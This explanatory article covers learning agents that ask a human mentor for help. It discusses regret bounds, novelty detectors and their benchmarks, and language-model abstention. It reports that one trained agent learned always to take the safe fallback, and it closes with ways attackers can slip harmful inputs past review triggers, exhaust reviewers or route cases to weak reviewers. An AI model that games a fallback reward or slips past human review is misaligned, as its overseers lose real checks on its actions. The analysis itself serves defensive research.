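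The product matters because small risks add up. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step looks negligible, but over 10,000 steps it leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Most learning theory asks only that the average loss per step go to zero, which this agent could achieve while almost certainly causing a disaster. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference between two products, where m(x) is the mentor's action on input x:

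regret = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

They require this total to go to zero as T grows. They also require the number of queries to be sublinear in T, so that the query rate goes to zero.

The agent never observes its payoffs. In practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how probable it was, so a reckless action that happened to turn out well would teach the agent nothing. It learns only from the mentor's actions, and it needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. For any two inputs x and x′,

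|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Both terms on the left are payoffs on the current input x. The first is for the mentor's action on x, and the second is for the action the mentor chose on x′. Under the inequality, copying an old answer reduces safety by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. If L is 1, copying an answer from a distance of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

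### Why some mentors are impossible to learn from

This assumption is not enough, because the worst-case regret of any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries goes to 1 (Theorem 4.1 in the paper). This means there are settings where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the most risk at the centre and none at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others, and the agent can only guess in sections where it hasn't asked.

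Suppose L is 1 and the agent takes a million steps with 1,000 queries, in a world with 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections get no query, so the agent guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but over 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

The proof requires more sections than the agent can query, but few enough that mistakes still carry real risk. With 500 sections, the agent could query them all. With a million, each would be so narrow that local generalization would keep the risk tiny, and even an agent that was wrong at every step would have at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the number of queries grows sublinearly, there is always a suitable number of sections between these extremes.

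The mentor in this proof follows a rule with no pattern across sections. Plaut and colleagues exclude such mentors by limiting the complexity of the policy class, the set of rules the mentor might follow. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. The class of rules of the form "block the action if its score is above some cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can block the lower of two scores and allow the higher. The class in the proof has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit.

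### The algorithm, step by step

For mentors with a simpler rule, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that combines a standard learning method with a novelty trigger. Before it starts, it replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight. It then repeats these steps:

1. With a fixed probability p, it queries the mentor, whatever the input is. It lowers the weight of every policy on the list that would have acted differently from the mentor. This part is a version of *Hedge*, a well-known method for learning which of many advisers to trust.
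2. It picks a policy and notes the action that this policy proposes. If there was no random query, it picks at random in proportion to the weights. If there was one, it picks a policy that fits the mentor's answer as well as possible.
3. It looks through the stored inputs on which the mentor took the proposed action, and finds the one nearest to the current input. If even that one is farther away than a threshold r, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
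4. If a stored input is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

The third step is stricter than an ordinary novelty detector because it counts only past inputs whose answer matches the one the agent proposes. If an agent proposes to delete a file, and the most similar files on record are ones the mentor kept, those records do not make the deletion familiar.

The random queries limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, because policies that disagree with the mentor lose weight, while the distance test limits the harm from each departure. If the agent takes a wrong action, the mentor took the same action on some input within distance r, so by local generalization the mistake adds at most Lr to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most Lr times the number of mistakes.

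In one dimension with a million steps, the recommended settings give r = 0.0001 and, ignoring constants and logarithms, about 100 mistakes. The total added risk is therefore about 0.01 times L.

### How slowly the query rate falls

Theorem 5.2 gives the general result for two possible actions. Let n be the number of dimensions of the input, v the complexity of the policy class, and D the largest distance between any two inputs. The expected regret and number of queries are then

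regret = O((vL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T)

queries = O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((v/σ) log T + Dⁿ))

O(·) means the quantity grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor. σ describes how unpredictable the inputs are. An adversary may choose the distribution of each input, but cannot make any region more than 1/σ times as likely as under uniform sampling. If the adversary can choose the exact inputs, σ no longer appears, and v must be the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite even for simple cutoff rules.

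The query rate, which is the number of queries divided by T, falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and sets D to 1.

| Dimensions | Query rate over a million steps | Regret over a million steps | Steps needed for a 10% query rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 10²² |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 10⁴² |

The company with 10,000 actions a day would take a million steps in 100 days. If a single number could describe each action, its query rate would by then be about 10%. With two numbers, it would need about 2,700 years to reach that rate. The regret column is also optimistic because it leaves out the factor log T, which is about 14 at a million steps. In five or ten dimensions, including that factor pushes the bound above 1, where it gives no protection.

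The algorithm makes random queries at a rate p of exactly T^(−1/(4n+2)) throughout a run. Bounds like these are often pessimistic, and an algorithm may do much better in practice, but the rate of random queries will not be lower than this. The theorem's claim that the query rate goes to zero means that an agent with a longer planned run can use a lower rate from the start.

### Most of the queries are random

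Theorem 5.1 shows where the queries come from. Let ε be the algorithm's main setting, which fixes the distance threshold at r = ε^(1/n). Without constants and logarithms, the bound on queries is

√(T/ε) + (v/σ)Tε + Dⁿ/ε

The first term counts the random queries. The other two come from the distance test. The last is roughly the number of stored answers needed to cover the input space at spacing r. With the ε used in Theorem 5.2, the first term grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the last as T^(4n/(4n+2)), so the random queries dominate if D, the spread of the inputs, is bounded and T is large enough.

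In one dimension with D = 1, a million steps lead to about 100,000 random queries and at most about 10,000 novelty queries. In ten dimensions, the figures are about 720,000 and 520,000. But the balance is sensitive to D. If D were 2 instead of 1, the last term in ten dimensions would be 1,024 times larger and exceed the total number of steps.

The algorithm uses a large share of its queries on inputs picked at random, many of them familiar, much like the company's random checks, so the theorem does not show that it is safe to ask *only* about unfamiliar inputs. Without the random queries, the agent might choose slightly wrong actions at every step, each with an added risk of up to Lr, and the total would stay small only if r were well below 1/T. Covering even a one-dimensional space at that spacing could take more than T queries, so the agent might have to ask about every input.

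### Environments with no way back

In the model above, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of inputs, so a bad action can't leave the agent in a worse position than the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction. Its agent moves through an environment in which each action affects the next state, some states can't be left, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. The agent has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster, and it is compared with a mentor who starts from the same state and chooses their own actions.

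The proof builds the agent in three stages. The first takes any standard learning method that is normally given the right answer at every step, and shows that it still works when given only a random sample of the answers. The second adds the distance test, which turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe. The third bounds the lost reward without changing the algorithm. If the agent's total added risk of catastrophe is R, and a catastrophe loses at most the reward from all T steps, the expected loss of reward is at most about T times R. Since R goes to zero, the average loss per step does too.

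The regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. Over a million steps, that gives a query rate of about 3% in one dimension and 53% in ten. These figures are better than the earlier paper's, mainly because the proof uses the fact that one policy in the class always agrees with the mentor. Random queries still outnumber novelty queries, by about 32,000 to 1,000 in one dimension. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that collecting examples in advance could help considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with queries.

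### Answering only inside known territory

Stronger assumptions about the problem's structure allow far fewer queries. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025) consider a system that must choose the right stored answer to each question or call an expert. A language model turns each question into an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents its meaning. They assume that the embeddings of questions with the same answer fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

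For each answer, the *Conservative Hull-based Classifier* stores the questions to which the expert has given that answer and takes their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. If a new question falls inside a hull, the classifier gives that hull's answer. Otherwise it asks the expert, and the hull for the expert's answer grows to include the new question. Each hull lies within the true region for its answer, so the classifier is never wrong, and it needs no random queries.

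The algorithm's regret, which here is proportional to the number of calls to the expert, grows as O(log^d T). In one dimension the regions are intervals. After t questions, the unexplored gap at each end of an interval contains about 1/t of future questions, so the expected number of calls grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is roughly the logarithm of T. For two answers and a million questions, the bound is about 55 calls. Plaut and colleagues' first algorithm would make about 100,000 calls in one dimension, but it doesn't assume convex regions or independent inputs.

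The advantage disappears in high dimensions, because random points enclose almost none of the space until there are exponentially many of them in the dimension d. Réveillard and colleagues say the bound is most informative only when the number of questions is that large. The smallest embeddings in their experiments had 784 dimensions, and e⁷⁸⁴ is about 10³⁴⁰. For practical use, they offer a variant that also answers questions outside the hulls if they are much closer to one hull than to any other. This variant had the lowest regret of the four methods they compared on a set of Quora questions with 1,103 possible answers, but it can answer wrongly and has no proven bound.

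The guarantee also requires that questions arrive independently from a fixed distribution. An adversary could keep choosing points between the nearest known examples on either side of a boundary, and the system would have to ask the expert or risk an error nearly every time. The convexity assumption can also fail. If harmless commands surround a dangerous one in the embedding space, their convex hull will contain it, and the classifier will approve it without asking.

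### A mentor who never tires

Both papers by Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the mentor's answers don't get worse as queries accumulate. This assumption matters because the algorithms make so many queries. Even in one dimension, the first algorithm would make about 1,000 queries a day at the company, where a reviewer can answer 240.

Low regret also doesn't ensure safety if the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor makes a catastrophic mistake in one of every 10,000 answers, 100,000 queries would produce about ten such mistakes, so a catastrophe is almost certain. The regret would still be close to zero, because a mentor who handled all million steps would almost certainly cause a catastrophe too. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee means little without a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest it may be better to avoid applications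 where no such mentor exists.

A tired mentor can also damage what the agent learns. If the mentor starts approving everything, each random query lowers the weight the agent gives to cautious policies, and each careless approval it stores makes similar actions look familiar. The theorems also assume that the mentor chooses the action, but many real reviewers only approve or reject what a system proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would never cause a complicated failure by accident may not recognise one when an agent proposes it.

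Some theorists have relaxed the assumption that the human is reliable. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the agent learns to correct each expert's answers while deciding which answers are worth requesting. The proof assumes that, for each expert, one fixed rule gives the best correction in every context. A reviewer who tires would presumably meet this assumption only if the context included some sign of fatigue, such as the number of queries already answered that day.

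Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. Their agent can act or abstain. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent learns nothing from it. They give an algorithm that acts only on inputs fairly close to familiar ones, and its average regret goes to zero if the inputs come from a fixed distribution. But if every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this, because acting might be beneficial or disastrous and the agent has no safe way to find out which. As in the other papers, the bound gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows.

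### A distance that tracks danger

Local generalization requires that similar inputs carry similar risks. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry nearly the same risk of cancer, so an answer about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption might fail when similarity is measured by size alone. A better representation would place the two spots far apart.

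The agent doesn't need to know this representation or the constant L, but it needs a program that correctly computes distances in the representation. For the company's agent, the paths to a temporary folder and to the customer database might differ by a single character. A program that compares spelling would treat them as nearly identical, and the agent could delete the database because a human had approved deleting the temporary folder. The theorem would still hold with a very large L, but its bound on regret would be useless.

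Without some assumption like this, catastrophe is unavoidable even for simple policy classes and well-behaved inputs, because a single departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody has built. Benchmark tests can measure how close real detectors come. The same group has run experiments with agents that can call a simulated expert.

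### A known policy class

The algorithms must also be given the policy class in advance, and the class must include the mentor's policy. A larger class is more likely to include it but is harder to search. For a class with VC dimension v, the first algorithm may need a list of up to (41/ε)^v policies, with a weight for each. With a million steps in one dimension, that upper limit is 410,000 policies if v is 1 and about 10⁵⁶ if v is 10.

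If the class is too small to contain the true rule, the learner can be confidently wrong. Suppose the bar has no single instigator, and fights break out only when Ann and Bob are both there without Cal. On the first night Ann and Bob fight, as before, and the learner concludes that Cal is the peacemaker and that either Ann or Bob is the instigator. When Ann later comes alone, there is no fight, so the learner concludes that Bob is the instigator. The next time Bob comes alone, it predicts a fight without asking, and is wrong. Li and colleagues listed the case where the true rule lies outside the class as an open problem.

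## Benchmark tests of novelty detectors

The theorems assume a program that can measure how far an input is from familiar ones. Real systems instead use a novelty detector, usually a short formula applied to the numbers inside a trained neural network. To test a detector, researchers train a network on some categories of pictures, give it new pictures from those categories and from others, and check whether the pictures from the other categories get higher novelty scores. On the standard image benchmarks, the best detectors are fairly good at detecting pictures very unlike the training ones, but they miss many new categories that resemble the old ones.

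### How detectors compute a score

The detectors that need the least computation use the network's output. A formula called softmax turns the network's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. Suppose a network trained to recognize cats, dogs and trucks gives a picture the logits 6, 2 and 1. The probability of "cat" is then e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹), or 97.6%. The highest probability serves as the network's confidence.

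Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a second picture with logits of 2, −2 and −3 also gets a confidence of 97.6%, although each logit is 4 lower than for the first picture. The energy score, which Miao and colleagues used at Gorongosa, also depends on the size of the logits. It is −log(e⁶ + e² + e¹) = −6.02 for the first picture and −2.02 for the second. Higher energy means less evidence for any known category, so a threshold of −4 would flag only the second picture.

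Other detectors use features, the numbers the network computes just before the logits. The simplest takes the average distance from a new picture's features to those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose one feature typically varies by 10 units among cat pictures and another by 1. A picture 10 units from the average in the first feature is ordinary, but one 5 units away in the second is very unusual, because dividing by the typical variation gives distances of 1 and 5. The full formula also corrects for features that vary together.

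A density model estimates the probability density of inputs without a classifier, and the detector flags inputs whose density is low. For example, if a measurement follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the density at 3 is about 1% of the density at 0, so a reading of 3 would look new.

The last approach compares several copies of a model, as the robot in *ThriftyDAgger* does. Suppose four copies must choose between "cat" and "dog". On one picture, every copy gives each animal a 50% chance. On another, two copies are 99% sure of a cat and two are 99% sure of a dog. The average prediction is 50:50 on both pictures, but the copies disagree only on the second. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure of this disagreement, which is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty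 of the individual copies. A 50:50 prediction has an uncertainty of 1 bit and a 99:1 prediction has 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0 bits on the first picture and 0.92 bits on the second. Franc and Paplham proved that measures of this kind equal the expected regret in their deferral rule, given a suitable loss function.

### From a score to a number of queries

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on the same sets of pictures. Its main measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen new picture gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

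The AUROC covers all thresholds, so it doesn't determine how many queries a system would make. A second measure, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR@95), does. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the new pictures, and measure the share of familiar pictures it also flags.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the same name for the reverse measure. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, then measure the share of new pictures that also pass. With plain confidence, that share averaged 66.5% over 14 networks and three sets of new pictures.

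Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 inputs belong to new categories. At this threshold, the detector would flag 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 495, and about 34 of the new ones. The reviewer would receive 529 queries, only 6% of them about new inputs, and would not be asked about the other 66 new inputs. Among the 495 familiar inputs, the reviewer would still find some pictures that the network had mislabelled.

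### Near and far novelty

Zhang and colleagues divided the foreign pictures into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the near group contains other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. They also tested ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors in per cent. ASH is a newer method that removes many values in a late layer of the network before computing a score.

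| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No method scored highest on every benchmark. ASH had the highest scores of these five on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10, so a designer can't choose a detector for a new application by its rank on an existing benchmark.

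The gap between near and far on ImageNet is partly due to how the foreign pictures were grouped. ImageNet's categories are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort these pictures by meaning, so they put the sets on which detectors performed worst in the near group. On CIFAR-100, where they did sort by content, confidence had a higher AUROC on the near group (80.3%) than on the far one (77.8%). A picture that looks foreign to a person can still produce network output similar to that for a known category.

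Combining ASH with a training method that mixes altered copies of each picture gave the best near score on ImageNet, 82.2%, and scored 96.1% on the far group. If the detector's scores for familiar and new pictures follow bell curves of equal width, the false-alarm rates at 95% detection are about 63% for the near group and 20% for the far group. A system that had to catch 95% of the new pictures in the near group would then send a reviewer about 6,300 of every 10,000 familiar pictures.

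In a harder version of the test, Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the 1,000 known categories and counted them as familiar. The near AUROC of confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods lost more than ten points. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because a person would not call a blurry dog a new kind of thing. But the network labelled only 54% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, compared with 76% of the original, so many of the familiar pictures wrongly flagged as new would have been useful queries.

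Larger networks trained on more varied pictures do better. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled pictures, beat a network of similar size trained only on ImageNet in every comparison. Li and colleagues tested a much larger version on ImageNet-OOD, a 2024 set of pictures whose categories don't overlap with ImageNet's 1,000. With a confidence threshold that passed 95% of familiar pictures, the larger version missed 56% of the unfamiliar ones, while a standard ImageNet network missed 77%.

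### House numbers that looked more likely than dogs

OpenOOD v1.5 left out density models because they had not been shown to work at ImageNet's scale and were generally less competitive. Many researchers had once expected these models to avoid the overconfidence of classifiers. But in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three kinds of density model on CIFAR-10 and found that they gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's pictures of dogs, trucks and horses. A detector that flags low density would have sent the dogs to a reviewer instead of the house numbers. The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets, including models trained on ImageNet and tested on house numbers.

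*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) calls the two kinds of picture "trivially separable" and uses them to test whether newer density models do any better.

Part of the explanation is that the point with the highest probability density can look nothing like a normal example. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values. If each value were drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the point with the highest density would be a blank picture, with every value at exactly 0. Nearly all samples would lie about √3072, or 55, units away from it. The blank picture would therefore get the best possible density score even though it looked unlike the samples.

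Researchers therefore proposed testing whether an input is typical rather than probable. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on what one measures. The blank picture is extremely unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of its values. Kirichenko and colleagues offered another explanation in 2020, that one common type of density model learns how neighbouring pixels relate rather than which objects a picture shows.

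Better density models have not solved the problem. Li and colleagues tested a modern image generator trained on ImageNet as a novelty detector. It flagged pictures of wildlife as unfamiliar reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy copies, although it had never trained on them.

They also give a simple example in which a more accurate model makes a worse detector. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and new ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. The accurate density model flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives lower density to larger values, so it flags only inputs on the right and reaches 92%. It does better because the new inputs here happen to be on the right, which no one could have learned from the familiar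 data.

### Whether novelty can be learned at all

If the new inputs were centred on −2 instead, the best detector would flag low values rather than high ones, but the familiar data would be the same. So no method that learns only from familiar data could match the best detector in both cases, even with unlimited examples.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied this difficulty in general in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough training data, comes as close as desired to the best possible detector. They found a necessary condition for learnability and used it to prove that detection cannot be learned in several settings. They note that some of the assumptions behind these results may not hold in practice. They also give theoretical support for some existing detectors.

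Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the standard is too strict because it requires a single amount of training data to be enough for every possible source of new inputs. If the amount can depend on the source, several of the negative results become positive. Garov and Chaudhuri also give algorithms for the learnable cases.

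For example, suppose new inputs never overlap with familiar ones but can come arbitrarily close. A detector could accept only inputs within a small radius of a training example, and shrink the radius as examples accumulate. It would eventually separate any given source of new inputs from the familiar ones, but would need more data for a closer source. The operator would know that the detector will eventually work, but not whether it works yet. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of overlapping bell curves, because additional familiar data can't show which side the new inputs will fall on.

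### Measuring something other than novelty

Li and colleagues object instead that common detectors don't measure novelty, even though new inputs are often easy to recognise. Confidence measures how strongly the network favours one *known* category over the others. Distance in feature space measures how unusual an input is in the features the network has learned. Neither necessarily changes when something new appears.

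A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks confidently labelled many images of dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks. Another network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. This task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so the network represented dogs much like cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

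Even when the network has useful features, a detector can't identify which ones matter. Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis distance an unfair advantage by letting it use only the combinations of features that best separated familiar pictures from a particular foreign set. This raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and wildlife.

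Li and colleagues also consider possible fixes. Adding the confidence and distance scores together helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other sets. Using disagreement among models has a deeper problem, because more data makes the models agree with each other even on inputs unlike any of that data. In a test with a related method, detection got worse as the familiar training set grew. Scaling up improves detection only slowly. To see how well any detector using a network's features could do, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and new pictures. With the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than five percentage points below 100%.

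This is a strong case against calling these scores novelty detectors, but a weaker one against using them to decide when to ask a human. Li and colleagues complain, for example, that confidence is low on familiar photographs that show several objects. But a reviewer might well want to see those photographs, since the network may name the wrong object.

Jürgens and colleagues tested how well such scores catch the errors of a program that identifies molecules from mass spectra, measurements of the fragments a molecule breaks into. They used a benchmark that avoids splitting similar molecules between the training and test sets. Disagreement-based estimates of what the program had not learned did not improve the selection of reliable answers. The program's confidence in its top candidate worked well and required almost no extra computation. The strongest trigger was the total uncertainty about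 the ranking of candidates, which combines disagreement with ordinary ambiguity.

### Novelty chosen in advance

Designers can also train a detector on examples of novelty, but the benefit depends on how well they predict which new inputs will appear. Li and colleagues taught a network three categories: keyboards, porcupines and "other", which contained cups and skyscrapers. The network later recognised bottles and cans as new, because they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice. In OpenOOD v1.5, the method that trains on foreign pictures had the best near score on CIFAR-100, 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its training pictures and one of the near test sets. Several methods that used no foreign pictures did better on the far group.

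The same limit applies to benchmarks as a whole. Researchers choose the new categories beforehand, so a high score is evidence that a detector can flag textures, house numbers or wildlife photographs, but much weaker evidence that it will flag the unfamiliar inputs a deployed system receives. Researchers also didn't select these pictures to evade the detector, as an adversary would.

Benchmarks also count every new input equally, whether or not it is dangerous. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used its confidence scores to flag new examples. At a threshold that passed 95% of familiar examples, the scores missed 95 to 96% of examples from a set of image captions and 83 to 88% from a set of questions paired with Wikipedia sentences. The captions came from a new source but posed the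 same task, so BART may have judged most of them correctly, in which case queries about them would have wasted a reviewer's time. A miss would matter more on the Wikipedia set because it posed a different task.

### Questions that a language model should not answer

BART's task had a training set to compare new sentences with. A modern chatbot, however, has trained on such a large share of published text that almost any question resembles something in its data, so "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. A question made of familiar words can also be impossible to answer. Researchers therefore mostly test *abstention*, which means declining to give a definite answer when none is justified.

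*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without giving its weight. A good reply would point out that the weight is missing, which amounts to asking the user for it. Other questions rest on false premises, concern events after the model's training or have no known answer. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

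The models abstained on nearly all the questions in a set of known unknowns, but on almost none in a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made hardly any difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped and caused few extra needless abstentions.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science. When they let one of the reasoning models think for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have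 internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. However, the 24% average comes from only two pairs of models, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when Kirichenko and colleagues varied its reasoning effort.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. Both versions offered the option to abstain. A model that can detect when no answer is right should abstain much more often on the second version.

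When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each, which brought Astra to 74%. If questions with and without a right answer were equally common, 54% of Astra's abstentions would be on questions without one, compared with 50% if it abstained at random.

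This test may penalize cautious models too heavily, since it counts every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is on the list. Abstaining is reasonable when a model lacks the information to answer, such as an obscure finding about the Arctic. When Astra did choose an answer, it was right more often than any other model.

Changing how often a model abstains is easier than improving its choice of when to abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example can change when a reasoning model abstains. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and a value in between for a safe fallback, such as abstaining or handing the task to another model. Ordinary training on this reward was unstable. In a maze task, the agent learned to always take the fallback whenever the fallback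 reward was 0.3 or more. They therefore changed the training objective so that such an agent would still have an incentive to attempt the task.

On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the new method cut a small model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model originally attempted every problem, it now answers about 27% of them and gets a third of those answers wrong. The fallback reward in this test was 0.8, so under Chow's rule the model would answer only when it had at least an 80% chance of being right.

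## Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker who chooses inputs to defeat a system can make its low average error rate meaningless. If the system errs on only one input in 10,000, the attacker who finds such an input can send it a thousand times, and the system will be wrong every time.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, tested *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network that learns when to abstain. They trained it on eight handwritten lower-case letters. Its error rate was 0.02% on new examples of these letters and 0.81% when half of the test letters were capitals. They then took one picture of each letter that a classifier had got wrong and added thousands of near-copies, each with a tiny change to a single pixel. The error rate on this test set rose to 76.78%. The network abstained on 24% of the set, compared with 21% of the ordinary letters, so a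 reviewer would hardly have noticed the attack from the number of queries.

Random checks give some protection, because an attacker can't avoid them by changing how an input looks. If someone slipped 1,000 harmful actions past the company's trigger in one day, the 20 random checks would have about an 86% chance of including at least one of them. If only one harmful action got past, the chance of checking it would be 0.2%.

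### What an attacker may want

An adversary may try to make a harmful input look familiar so that the system handles it without asking. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of spammers who alter explicit images to get them past automatic filters, sometimes with something as obvious as a large coloured rectangle. In the company's cost model, this attack lowers s, the share of harmful actions that the trigger flags.

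An attacker can also use up the query budget by making harmless inputs look new, which raises f, the share of harmless actions flagged. An extra 33 queries a day would overload the company's reviewer. Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker who tampers with a model's training data can cause many more inputs to go to people (cited in Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, *Confidential Guardian*, 2025).

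If several reviewers share the work, an attacker may try to steer a case to the one least able to judge it. Success would raise m, the probability that the reviewer approves a harmful action. The log would still record that a human decided the case, as intended.

### Novelty detectors under attack

Tests of attacked detectors usually allow only small changes to each picture, chosen to push its novelty score in the wrong direction. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector that sees only a few normal pictures before it has to recognise abnormal ones. The attack cut its AUROC from above 75% to between 21% and 34% on three datasets. This is worse than guessing, because when a normal picture was compared with an abnormal one, the detector usually gave the normal one the higher novelty score. A defence lowered the AUROC on unaltered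 pictures by at most 3.1 percentage points, and it worked better when the detector had more normal pictures to compare with.

Defended detectors still lose much of their accuracy under strong attack. *RODEO* (2025) trained a detector on one CIFAR-10 category at a time and treated the other nine as new. Its average AUROC was 87.4% on unaltered pictures and 85.6% against an attacker who couldn't see inside the network. Under the strongest attack, the average fell to 69.3%, and the score for the hardest category was 53.6%. If the detector's scores for familiar and new pictures follow bell curves of equal width, the fall from 87.4% to 69.3% means that a detector set to catch 95% of new pictures would wrongly flag about 82% of familiar ones, up from about 51%.

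The AUROC can also understate the damage. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a strong attack on its defended detector reduced the AUROC by only 6.72% but doubled FPR@95, a metric closer to what an operator would experience.

Making the classifier robust may not help the detector. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a toy problem that has two familiar categories and two regions of unfamiliar inputs, placed so that a perfectly robust solution exists. The example suggests training has to include attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

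### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

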